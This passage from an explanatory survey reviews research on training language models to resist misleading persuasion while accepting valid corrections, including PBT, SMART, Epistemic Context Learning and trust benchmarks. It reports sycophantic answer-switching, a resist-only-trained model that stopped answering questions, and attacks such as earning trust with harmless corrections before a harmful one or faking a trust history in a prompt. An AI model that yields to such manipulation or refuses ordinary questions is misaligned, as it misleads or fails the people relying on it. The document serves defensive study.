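| 4 | B, using emotion, gives in: "Fine, Canberra." | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B, using credentials, gives in: "Canberra, then." | 1 | 1 |

One tree can provide training examples of both resisting and accepting. Two replies to the same turn form a preference pair when their answers differ, and the reply with the higher score is preferred. At turn 3, refusing outscores agreeing 3 to 0, which gives one example of resisting. At turn 4, both replies that give in outscore the one that insists on Sydney, which gives two examples of accepting.

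However, the scoring formula as written can reward rejecting a valid correction more than accepting it. Suppose A had started with Sydney and B with Canberra. If A accepts the correction, it earns one point and the branch ends. If A repeats "Sydney", it earns nothing for that reply directly, but B then writes three more replies arguing for Canberra, and A's reply gets three points from those. This may be one reason the trees produced more examples of resisting than of accepting. Averaging the points over all the replies in a branch would fix this case, because accepting would score 1 and repeating "Sydney" would score 0.75.

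Stengel-Eskin and colleagues balanced the two kinds of pair by discarding some resistance examples. The training set had 3,554 pairs. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies and then ran DPO on the pairs. They trained the two debaters and also Llama-3.1-70B, which had not taken part in the debates.

### What balanced training achieved

For comparison, they also trained models on only the acceptance pairs or only the resistance pairs. The balanced test uses new debates, half of which push the model from a right answer to a wrong one and half the reverse. In the misinformation test, an adversary argues for a false answer over several rounds. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three runs.

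| Training | Right after a wrong correction | Right after a valid correction | Balanced accuracy | Misinformation adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 85.8% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 15.1% |
| Balanced (PBT) | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 22.7% |

Resist-only training made the model less open and also hurt its accuracy on ordinary trivia. Before anyone challenged it, the model averaged 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model, and in some runs it stopped answering questions at all. A model that won't answer can't adopt misinformation, so the 15.1% misinformation rate makes the training look more effective than it was. That rate also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points.

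The smaller models showed the same pattern, so balanced training probably does produce less resistance than resist-only training. Llama-3.1-8B adopted misinformation 8.5 percentage points less often after resist-only training than after balanced training, and Mistral-7B 24.7 points less often. Balanced training reduced Mistral's adoption of misinformation only from 44.0% to 41.8%.

Most of PBT's gain on the balanced test came from resisting. The 70B model improved by 26 points when pushed toward a wrong answer and by 7 when pushed toward a right one. Acceptance rose by only 1 point in Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 6 in Mistral. These results are therefore better evidence that a model can learn to resist without becoming stubborn than that it can learn to accept more good advice.

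Before persuasion-balanced training (PBT), the 70B model's accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 40.1% when a user asked "Are you sure?" After PBT, the same question changed its accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.4%.

### Strong and weak models on one team

The researchers then paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model and had them discuss trivia questions until they agreed or ran out of turns. With two untrained models, the team's accuracy depended heavily on which one spoke first. When the 8B model started, the discussion improved its answers, but when the 70B model started, the discussion made its answers worse, and the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower. Both models had already answered alone, so the one that started was also the first to read the other's answer and be swayed by it.

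PBT removed most of this effect. Average team accuracy rose from 71.7% to about 74%. When the trained 70B model went first, the team scored 2.1 points lower than the 70B model did alone. The improvement carried over to yes-or-no questions that need some common sense. Untrained pairs scored 78.5% or 73.2% on these questions, depending on the order, while pairs with a PBT model scored 77.7% or 78.5%. PBT did no better than the untrained pair in its better order, but the order mattered much less.

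This addresses only half of the problem Pappu and colleagues found. In their teams, the less informed members failed to defer. Here, only the stronger model received PBT, so the experiment shows that PBT can teach a better-informed model to resist persuasion by a weaker one. To test deference, researchers could train the 8B model and check whether it follows the 70B model more often when the 70B model is right.

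### It learned to judge plausibility

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict whether an 8B PBT model would adopt the other side's answer in a conversation or keep its own. The six inputs included how confident each side sounded, how uncertain the model was and whether the proposed answer was right. The regression predicted 96.4% of the model's decisions correctly, and 95.9% when its only inputs were the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative.

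The regression gave the two probabilities equal and opposite weights, so in effect it compares them. The model switches when the proposed answer's probability is high enough relative to that of its own answer. This is a decent rule for trivia, where a model can often recognise a right answer it failed to produce. It also protects against bluster, since how confident each side sounded made no significant difference.

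A model that only compares how plausible the options are can reject an expert's correct advice. Suppose the hospital assistant gives the standard dose a probability of 60% and half that dose 5%. Such a model keeps the standard dose, because it seems 12 times as likely. But suppose the sender, who recommends the half dose, is known to be right 95% of the time. She would recommend the half dose 95% of the time when it is right, and at most 5% of the time when the standard dose is right. Her message therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the half dose by at least 19, which makes it the better bet by at least 19 to 12. Real experts are most valuable in these cases, because they can correct the model's answer instead of only confirming it.

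The finding is a little unclear. The researchers measured each probability by making the model state the answer after the words "Final answer:", but they don't specify whether the debate came before those words. If it did, the probabilities already include the effect of the other side's arguments, so it would be unsurprising that they predict the model's next answer. A convincing expert might then be able to raise the probability of an unlikely answer. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that a PBT model would defer to an expert whose answer it finds implausible.

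Both debaters in the training data argued from credentials, as readily for wrong answers as for right ones. The instructions for the agreeable listener called the other model an expert that is always right, whatever it had said. A model trained on such debates should learn that claims of expertise are worthless, and it partly did. When the adversary boasted of credentials, balanced training cut Llama-3.1-8B's adoption of misinformation from 48.5% to 31.9%. Anyone reusing the method should keep the role instructions out of the training examples, because otherwise the model may learn to distrust a system prompt that truthfully names an expert.

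### Rewarding the reasoning before the answer

A model that can't judge the source can still think before it gives in. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to do this with a method called SMART. SMART also builds a tree, but the branches are different lines of reasoning within one reply.

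The search branches more where the model is uncertain. At the start of each reasoning step, it takes the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90%, and continues from each. A leading token with 95% produces one branch, while five leading tokens with 30%, 25%, 20%, 16% and 9% produce four, because the first four already pass 90%. When choosing which existing branch to extend, the search also gives less explored branches a bonus, which is larger where the model is uncertain.

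A complete line of reasoning earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. Each step along the way also earns a progress reward:

$$r_t = H_{t-1} - H_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers after reasoning step $t$, which measures how uncertain the model still is. A step that takes the model from 50:50 between two answers to 90:10 reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47 and receives a reward of about 0.53 before rescaling. This reward is the same whichever answer gets the 90%, so the final reward for being right has to discourage confident mistakes.

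Reinforcement learning then uses the stored reasoning and credits each step with the rewards that follow it, unlike the outcome version of GRPO. On Llama-2-7B, reinforcement learning made more difference than the search did. After a user challenged correct answers, the model trained with the full method was 51.6% accurate, compared with 32.2% for a model trained only to imitate the same reasoning through supervised fine-tuning.

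Beigi and colleagues also tested for over-correction. They took 1,000 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added a tentative hint from the user with the right answer. The table compares how often models accepted the hint with how accurate they were when a question contained a user's mistake. Each range covers Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Accuracy despite a user's mistake | Valid corrections accepted |
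|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 4.2–9.3% | 60.9–75.2% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 20.1–23.8% | 27.4–46.7% |
| GRPO | 28.0–37.0% | 35.9–50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6–50.3% | 64.8–79.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy, which used synthetic examples of disagreeing with mistaken users, produced models that rejected more than half of the valid corrections and still got most of the misleading questions wrong. Having models think step by step without training did not fix sycophancy either, because they used the extra words to justify whatever the user had said. When nobody misled them, the models' accuracy was 48.4% to 56.7%, and SMART came close to that.

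Every hint in the over-correction test was correct, so a model that believed every tentative user would score 100%. The comparison also lacks an acceptance rate for the untrained models without special prompting, so we can't tell whether SMART made them more receptive or only preserved their existing receptiveness. The skill also didn't transfer fully to new wording. When the challenge changed from "I don't think that's right, are you sure" to a more hesitant version, Llama-2's accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 51.6% for the original wording. That was still higher than GRPO's 16.7%.

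SMART lowered scores on general tests of coding, knowledge and arithmetic by between 0.6 and 2.9 points. Like PBT, it needs questions with known answers, and it gives the model no information about who is speaking.

### Later balanced datasets

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a much larger balanced dataset. They used 1,300 multiple-choice questions from a hard academic exam and 946 about safety, for which the right answer is the harmless option. GPT-4o-mini wrote arguments for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one, using the same six styles for both, including appeals to evidence, expert endorsements and emotional pleas. Each conversation had three rounds of persuasion.

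They called their method Holistic DPO. Its preferred replies politely refute wrong arguments and accept right ones, and a small share of the examples reward a right first answer. The full set had 24,486 resistance pairs and 22,722 acceptance pairs. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer after three rounds, along with $d'$, the measure from the last section of how well it distinguishes good corrections from bad ones.

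| Training | Knowledge: accepted right / wrong | $d'$ | Safety: accepted right / wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% / 96.7% | 0.4 | 71.7% / 94.2% | −1.0 |
| Resist only, 20% of the data | 92.3% / 72.1% | 0.8 | 64.8% / 13.6% | 1.5 |
| Resist only, all the data | 14.4% / 6.6% | 0.4 | 1.2% / 0.7% | 0.2 |
| Balanced, 20% of the data | 96.5% / 84.3% | 0.8 | 86.4% / 24.6% | 1.8 |
| Balanced, all the data | 89.4% / 73.5% | 0.6 | 70.3% / 14.0% | 1.6 |

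Tan and colleagues present the balanced model as a strong compromise. It is one on the safety questions, but on the knowledge questions it still gave in to nearly three-quarters of the misleading arguments. Resist-only training on a fifth of the data gave almost the same two rates as balanced training on all of it, with about a ninth as many examples. The acceptance examples clearly prevented the collapse that came with further resist-only training. These seem to be single training runs, so the smaller differences in $d'$ may be noise, but there is no sign that more data made the model more discerning.

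Plausibility would explain why safety questions are easier, since a model can usually recognise a dangerous option without help. On the academic exam, the model got only 37% of the questions right to begin with, so its sense of what is plausible was unreliable. Both results also cover only two of the test's four cells.

The best training method may depend on the model. Ma and colleagues' joint DPO training, described in the last section, improved both resistance and updating in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, without the rejected replies, also improved both in 9, but each of the two Llama models succeeded on one fewer dataset, while Qwen3-8B went from one to three. Qwen3-8B yielded more to unsupported pressure on three of the four datasets after joint DPO, but less on three after joint supervised fine-tuning. Training only on updating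 had the opposite problem from training only on resistance. On algebra questions, it made Llama-3.1-8B accept good evidence 15 points more often, but also yield to unsupported pressure 11.7 points more often.

Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture has also worked for models that process audio. In *Hearing is Believing?*, training on a mixture of 5,000 examples made these models adopt misleading feedback less often and, in many settings, accept valid corrections more often. The paper points out that a model can get better at resisting just by deferring to users less, so only the second improvement suggests better judgement.

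Most of these training experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and PBT's 70B model dates from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how the same data would affect a current frontier model. Tests of stronger models have tended to change how the model runs instead of training it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 right and wrong hints for 500 school mathematics problems and used a separate process to check its reasoning. With this check, the model followed none of the wrong hints and accepted 88% of the right ones. With four ordinary methods of self-correction, it accepted every right hint but also followed 7.8% to 11.4% of the wrong ones. Checking the reasoning works well for arithmetic but would help less with the pharmacist, because the model can't work out last night's blood result by reasoning.

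### Choices in building a dataset

None of these studies varied the mix of resistance and acceptance examples in small steps. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared only resistance examples, only acceptance examples and an even split, while Tan and colleagues kept close to an even split at every size. The share of resistance pairs in Ma and colleagues' joint sets ranged from 19% for Llama-3.2-3B to 56% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3 did worst with joint DPO, but it had also yielded least before training, so the mix may not be the cause.

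An even split is a reasonable place to start, but any split affects which way the model leans when it can't tell a good correction from a bad one. In the earlier calculation, a 70:30 split led a DPO-trained model to comply almost every time. A developer who expects mostly impostors, or whose assistant can delete records, should include more resistance examples for those situations. She should also save copies of the model during training and measure how often each accepts good corrections and bad ones. In Tan and colleagues' results, the copies trained on the least data were best at telling the two apart.

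The developer next has to decide who writes the arguments. Small debating models are cheap to run, but a model trained on their arguments may not cope with better ones. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a 3-billion-parameter model much more persuasive. During training it tried to persuade only Llama-3.1-8B, but it also became better at persuading Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A developer could use such a model to write more persuasive wrong arguments, but using a frontier model is probably simpler, since frontier models were still more persuasive.

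The training data needs arguments for both right and wrong answers, but models often refuse to argue for harmful ones. In Tan and colleagues' safety data, 11.8% of the emotional arguments based on fear or guilt failed to support the wrong answer they were assigned, compared with about 0.1% for right answers. The researchers had six other models rewrite the failures and edited fewer than 100 by hand. This was sensible, but it means that text from the substitute writers is more common among the arguments for wrong answers, and a model could learn to recognize their style. A simple check is to remove the answers from the arguments and train a small classifier to predict whether each argument supports a right or wrong answer. If it does much better than chance, it may be picking up on style, though the arguments for wrong answers may also just be worse.

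Labels are harder to get when there is no answer key. One option is to label the evidence instead of the answer. For one of their datasets, Ma and colleagues had a model with web search write short notes from Wikipedia. The model had to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation, or report failure if it couldn't find one. The researchers had first let a model write notes from the known answer and its own memory, and those earlier notes remained in that dataset's training data. Quotations make it possible to check whether the source supports the claim, but not whether the source is right.

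For the hospital assistant, the developer could write a program that invents patients. The program sets whether each patient's kidney function dropped, generates a blood result that is wrong 2% of the time, and then produces messages from pharmacists and impostors. Because she set the rates, she can compute an evidence-based label for every example. The examples will be less realistic, since actual wards contain odd cases that her program won't include, so she should have pharmacists review a sample.

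The last choice is how to keep the source separate from the quality of the argument. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that better reasoning persuaded models more, but among casual rebuttals, self-assured ones succeeded most often. In Tan and colleagues' tests, just repeating a wrong answer persuaded the open models 76% of the time, and adding evidence or logic didn't help. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, evidence raised the rate from 32% to 41%. If all the verified pharmacists in a dataset write careful explanations and all the impostors write badly, the model can learn to trust good writing and ignore the verification.

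To prevent this, the developer can give each kind of sender the same range of arguments. Suppose she has 1,000 messages from verified senders, of which 950 are right, and 1,000 from unverified senders, of which 400 are right. In each group, she gives strong arguments to half of the right messages and half of the wrong ones, including half of the 50 wrong messages from verified senders. Messages with strong arguments are then right 67.5% of the time, as are messages with weak ones. Only verification helps the assistant judge which messages are right, because 95% of those from verified senders are right, compared with 40% of the rest. The assistant still needs some way to receive that verification, or to learn from a source's past record.

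Training on this dataset alone would teach the model that reasons don't matter. Outside the dataset, sound arguments tend to support right answers, and an unverified stranger who points out a real arithmetic mistake should be believed. So the developer also needs examples with no verification, where the model can judge only by whether the argument is sound. Some of the sound arguments in these examples should be short and clumsy, and some of the faulty ones should be long and polished.

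## Rewarding models for learning who is reliable

When the hospital assistant can't tell whether a correction is right, it may still know how the sender's earlier corrections turned out. That record helps because it combines several judgements. Suppose one colleague is always right, another is always wrong, and the assistant can pick the better of their answers to a single question 70% of the time. If it reviews their answers to five earlier questions and chooses the colleague who seemed right more often, it picks the better colleague 84% of the time, provided its mistakes on the five questions are independent.

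*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method based on this idea. The method makes models better at using a reliable source, but also more likely to follow that source when it starts giving wrong answers.

### How Epistemic Context Learning works

Each training example has a question $Q$ with a known answer, the answers $\mathcal{R}$ that other models (the peers) have just given, and a history $\mathcal{H}$ of $T$ earlier rounds:

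$$\mathcal{H} = \{(Q^{(k)}, \mathcal{R}^{(k)})\}_{k=1}^{T}$$

Here $Q^{(k)}$ is the question asked in round $k$ and $\mathcal{R}^{(k)}$ is the set of answers the peers gave to it. Most experiments used five rounds. The history doesn't mark any answer as right or wrong, so the model has to grade the old answers itself.

In the ordinary one-stage version, the model reads the history, the question and the peers' answers together, then replies. Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) splits this into two stages:

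1. The model reads only the history and writes a profile $B$ of its peers, such as how many questions each one got right.
2. The model reads the profile, the current question and the peers' current answers, and gives its own answer. It no longer sees the history.

Because the model can't see the current question in the first stage, it can't pick the answer that sounds best and then call its author reliable.

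### What an outcome reward taught on its own

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether ordinary training would teach models to use their peers' past answers to judge who is reliable. They gave small models two peers, one right on every question, past and present, and the other always wrong. They trained the models in one stage, using GRPO with a reward for right answers, then tested them with the peers' current answers changed in two ways. In the swapped test, the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. In the all-wrong test, both peers were wrong. The results below are for Qwen 2.5-3B on Math500, a set of mathematics problems.

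| What the model saw from its peers | Normal | Swapped | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |

Zhou and colleagues don't state the size of this test, but every percentage they report for it is a multiple of 1/37, so it probably had 37 questions. With reasoning visible, swapping the peers therefore reduced the model's right answers by only two. If the model had relied on the peers' record, it would have got nearly everything wrong. It was mostly judging their reasoning, which is sensible when the reasoning is good enough to judge.

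The results when both peers were wrong are more worrying. The model solved 24 of 37 problems (64.9%) after the same kind of training without peers, but only 2 when shown two wrong answers, a drop far too large to be noise. One of the two peers had always been right during training, so the model could earn the reward by choosing between their answers without solving anything. On coding problems, its accuracy in the answers-only condition fell from 75.7% to 12.2% when both peers were wrong.

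### A separate reward for reading the record

Splitting the task into two stages doesn't by itself solve the training problem, because the profile affects an outcome reward only through the final answer. A model can write an accurate profile and still answer incorrectly, or write a bad profile and answer correctly.

A later experiment shows how weak this signal can be. Qwen3-4B answered 66.7% of difficult science questions correctly after naming the reliable peer, and 57.9% after naming the wrong one. At those rates, a developer would need about 240 profiles of each kind before the difference in average reward reached twice its standard error. (The two percentages come from only 40 questions, so this is a rough illustration.)

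Zhou and colleagues therefore reward the first stage separately. The model must end its profile by naming the most reliable peer, and it receives

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it names the reliable peer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model still receives the outcome reward in the second stage. Adding the naming reward to one-stage training lowered the answers-only model's accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 55.4% in coding. The researchers found that the model earned the naming reward by looking for clues in the current answers instead of studying the history.

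The two-stage version did better.

| Test | One stage | Two stages, outcome reward | Two stages, naming reward too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answers only | 73.0% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 86.5% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Coding, answers only | 75.7% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Coding, with reasoning | 86.5% | 91.9% | 100% |

Because the scores are perfect, five mathematics answers must have changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. The coding percentages fit a test of 74 problems, which means ten changes in the same direction, and the chance of that is about 0.2%. The coding gain is therefore unlikely to be luck, while the mathematics gain could just about be luck. A score of 37 out of 37 is also compatible with a true accuracy of around 92%.

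A model earns the naming reward by identifying the peer who is actually more reliable, even if the history points to someone else. These tests can't reveal this weakness, because it never matters when one peer is always right. But suppose one source is right 95% of the time and another 80%, and each has answered five questions. The better source has the better record 57% of the time, they tie 34% of the time, and the worse source is ahead 8% of the time. When the worse source is ahead, a model that correctly follows the record would lose the reward.

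*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) addresses a similar problem by rewarding a model's stated beliefs according to the evidence it has seen, because an outcome reward also rewards lucky guesses. A developer could adapt this by asking the model for the probability $p$ that a source will answer the next question correctly, and giving a reward of $1-(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the source is right and 0 if not. The average reward is highest when $p$ equals the true chance given the record. This method also doesn't require anyone to decide which source is the reliable one.

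### How much the training added

The main evaluation was harder, with four peers instead of two. In its adversarial setting, one peer always argued for the right answer, while the other three argued confidently for wrong ones. The same model wrote all the arguments, so their style gave few clues about which peer was right. The table shows results when models saw only the peers' answers. The test set has 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA.

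| Model and test | One stage without history, trained | Two stages, untrained | Two stages, trained with naming reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 70.0% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 71.1% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 47.5% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 45.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |

Training helped Qwen3-8B considerably, but Qwen3-4B got most or all of its improvement from the history and the two-stage prompt, before any training. The naming reward did not consistently beat the outcome reward. It gave higher accuracy in nine of 16 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. The comparisons covered both models, both tests, friendly and adversarial peers, and answers with and without reasoning.

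Without training, the larger models DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer from the history at least 93% of the time on MMLU-Pro and at least 85% on GPQA. On GPQA, the two trained Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The history doesn't include the right answers, so a model that struggles with the questions also struggles to grade its peers. A developer working with a strong model should try the two-stage prompt first and train only if the prompt falls short.

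### When a trusted source turns

A model that relies on its sources' track records should do worse when the source with the best record starts giving wrong answers, and every model did worse in the swapped test on MMLU-Pro. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows how often the trusted peer could start giving wrong answers before the model would have done better alone.

| Model | Alone | Trusted peer right | Trusted peer wrong | Break-even share of turns |
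|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 87.8% | 77.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 87.8% | 78.9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 97.8% | 66.7% | 39% |

Zhou and colleagues treat the drop as proof that ECL works, since a model that ignored the record wouldn't lose anything. I agree that the drop shows the model is using the record, but it also measures how much damage a trusted source can do. GPT-5-mini had the best combination of results, gaining almost 8 points from a reliable peer and ending only 1 point below its solo score when the peer turned against it.

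The break-even figures are generous because the swap leaves the right answer visible under another peer's name. The all-wrong test removes that answer. Zhou and colleagues ran this test with ECL only on untrained models, using GPQA. A profile naming one of the wrong peers as trustworthy made Gemini 3 Flash much easier to mislead. The model scored 90.0% alone, 72.5% with four wrong peers and no history, and 35.0% when it also had the profile.

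Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a trusted pharmacist normally sends corrections that the assistant can't check, and one day sends a false one that looks the same, the assistant will accept that one too.

The researchers also tried having the model work out its own answer first and adding that answer to the second stage. Accuracy against all-wrong peers rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, including from 35.0% to 55.0% for Gemini. Accuracy with a loyal peer fell in only two of the 12. This step is easy to add, but Gemini still did far worse than it would have alone. Zhou and colleagues also suggest training on adversarial examples. Their reliable peer never made a mistake in training, so training did not reward a model for learning when to overrule it.

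### Updating a record after a betrayal

After a trusted source has given a wrong answer, the model has to decide how much trust to withdraw. Suppose it starts with no idea how reliable a source is, treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $S$ right answers and $F$ wrong ones, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the next answer is right at

$$p = \frac{1+S}{2+S+F}.$$

This assumes that the source's accuracy never changes. If it might change, the model can discount old evidence, for example by multiplying both counts by 0.8 before adding each new answer.

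| Record so far | Estimate without discounting | Estimate with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 50% | 50% |
| 5 right | 86% | 81% |
| 5 right, then 1 wrong | 75% | 65% |
| 20 right | 95% | 86% |
| 20 right, then 1 wrong | 91% | 71% |

Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time on its own and follows the source whenever the source's estimated accuracy is higher. After 20 right answers from the source, the undiscounted estimate falls below 60% only after 14 wrong answers in a row, while the discounted estimate does so after two.

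Discounting can also make an assistant ignore good advice. With a factor of 0.8, its estimate of a source's reliability can never rise above 86%, even if the source is always right. An assistant that is right 90% of the time on its own would therefore never defer to that source. The developer has to choose the factor according to how often she expects sources to change. She could also keep the full count and start discounting only when something suggests that a source may have changed, such as a login from a new device.

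Neither method protects against the first wrong answer. An attacker can earn a good record with 20 harmless corrections and then send a harmful one. The break-even rule from earlier limits the damage because it takes the stakes into account. If wrongly accepting a correction is ten times as harmful as wrongly refusing it, this assistant should follow only a source that is at least 96% reliable. Twenty right answers aren't quite enough to establish that, so the assistant should check the blood result or keep its own answer.

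### How models react to a record

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and earlier on BenchForm, a benchmark in which six other agents all give the same answer before the tested model replies. In one condition, the agents are right for several rounds and then wrong, and in another the order is reversed. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

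A good record made most models more willing to follow the group when it was wrong. GPT-4o abandoned 24.4% of its right answers when the group was wrong and had no history, and 37.9% when the group was wrong but had previously been right. A bad record could drive a model away from right answers even when the group agreed with them. Llama 3.1-405B abandoned 43.2% of its right answers in that case.

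Weng and colleagues count both kinds of change as conformity errors, but the changes may be partly rational. If a group has been wrong five times out of five, then by the formula above, its next answer has about a 14% chance of being right. Suppose the model is 70% sure of its own answer to a two-option question, and then the group gives the same answer. The model's confidence should fall to 28%. If the question has four options and the group's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the model's confidence should fall only to 54%, so it should keep its answer. A benchmark that scores only the final answer can't distinguish models that overreact to the group's record from models that use it properly.

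KAIROS, from *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), also gives models a history of earlier rounds, but its "trust level" measures how often a peer had agreed with the tested model, not how often the peer had been right. As this level rose from 0 to 100%, the share of right answers that Qwen2.5-14B kept when peers offered a plausible wrong one fell from 67.5% to 54.0%. The share of wrong answers it corrected when peers offered the right one rose from 67.1% to 72.5%.

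In KAIROS, whether a peer supports or opposes the model in the current round is random, regardless of the peer's trust level. The best strategy is therefore to ignore the history, and these shifts show models trusting peers because of past agreement that predicts nothing. The training examples seem to have the same property. Song and colleagues trained models with GRPO on the full social context, but if that training taught the models anything about peers' records, it would have been to ignore them.

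The training results are still useful for comparing methods. After supervised fine-tuning, models kept about 16 percentage points fewer of their right answers and corrected about 7 points more of their wrong ones. GRPO kept most of the improvement in correcting wrong answers, and models held on to almost as many right answers as before training. It is unclear how much robustness to social influence was lost, if any. According to the paper's abstract, the best GRPO setup reduced it, but according to the results section, it was comparable to that of the original models.

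In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by what models would pay to check. In the game, four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each knows one part and can pay a coin to check another agent's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password, a random agent dies. Chen controlled one teammate's accuracy and compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games.

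With a teammate who was always right, GPT-5.1 made 2.8 checks per game without memory and 0.4 with it, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 to 1.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. In the games with an unreliable teammate, 99% of Gemini's agents' deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. Training a model to distrust everyone could cause the same failure to act.

Models also differed in how much they focused their checks on a teammate that had failed. After the teammate failed once in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at that teammate, up from 7%. Opus stayed at about 25%, an even split over the four parts of the password. Timing also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, which aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate when the failures came in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when they came in games 1 and 5.

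By the end of the run, the discounting rule above would leave the model more suspicious after failures in games 1 and 5 than after two failures in a row, because game 5 is more recent. Chen suggests that after two failures in a row, agents write a firm story into the summary they carry between games. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect because the averages for the spread-out failures include games before the second failure. Each condition also had only ten runs. Even so, a developer may get more consistent behaviour by giving the model counts of right and wrong answers than by letting it write its own account.

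### Short records, other subjects and missing feedback

ECL worked with as few as two past rounds. With peers' reasoning visible, Qwen3-4B scored 87.8% after two rounds, 90.0% after five and 88.9% after eight, compared with 78.9% without a history. But in this test one peer was always right and the others always wrong, so a single question could reveal which peer to trust. Real sources are closer in quality, and a new one has no record. For a new sender, the assistant should start with the average reliability of new senders, which may be well below 50% if attackers can create new accounts.

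The reliable peer was also reliable on every subject. Zhou and colleagues propose selecting past questions that resemble the current one, but they didn't test this. A simpler approach is to give less weight to answers from other subjects. If the pharmacist has been right about five doses and now comments on an X-ray, the developer might count each answer about a dose as a fifth of an answer. The pharmacist's estimated reliability would then be 67% instead of 86%. The developer should set that fraction from data on how well accuracy in one subject predicts accuracy in the other, and the fraction may be close to zero.

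Missing feedback is the hardest of these problems. If nobody reveals the right answers, a model may grade its peers by whether they agree with it. In the earlier example, the model is right 60% of the time and the expert 95%, and they agree on only 59% of questions. A copy of the model that makes the same mistakes will agree with it every time, so grading by agreement would rank the copy far above the expert. ECL avoids this only to the extent that a model can recognise a right answer it wouldn't have produced itself.

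Some feedback arrives late. A blood result may confirm a correction the next morning, and the hospital's software could add it to the pharmacist's record. How the assistant uses its sources also affects what it can learn about them. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a model can reserve routes from two advisers or rely on one. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first, 1.837 compared with 1.860 for relying on one. But it reveals only whether at least one route worked, and its cost over three rounds is higher, 9.282 compared with 8.681.

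The developer can have staff verify a random sample of the corrections that nobody would otherwise check. The sample has to be random because if the assistant looks up results only when a correction seems suspicious, the graded record will consist mostly of doubtful cases, and a good pharmacist will look less reliable than she is.

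## Supplying trust from outside the conversation

A pharmacist's record helps the assistant only if nobody can fake it. Zhou and colleagues supplied each peer's history as ordinary text in the prompt, which was safe because they wrote the prompt themselves. In the hospital, an impostor could begin his message with five invented exchanges in which he turned out to be right every time.

More training alone can't teach a model to tell real experts from manipulators, because a manipulator can copy any wording the model learns to trust. Evidence of who someone is has to arrive through a channel that manipulators can't write to, and the model has to learn to look for it there and ignore copies elsewhere.

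### How chat formats mark the speaker

Chat models already have channels of this kind. The software around the model stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists five roles: system (OpenAI), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model) and tool (a program the model has called). Before the model reads the conversation, the software joins the messages into one text and puts a reserved marker at the start of each one. The application sets the role. A user can type the word "system", but well-built software won't turn that word into the marker.

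A role shows which channel a message came through, but not who typed it or whether it is true. It also offers no protection against the application itself, since developers can send OpenAI's models any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

The model also has to learn that the markers matter. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use OpenAI's newer ranking, which places developers between system and user, and write the rule as

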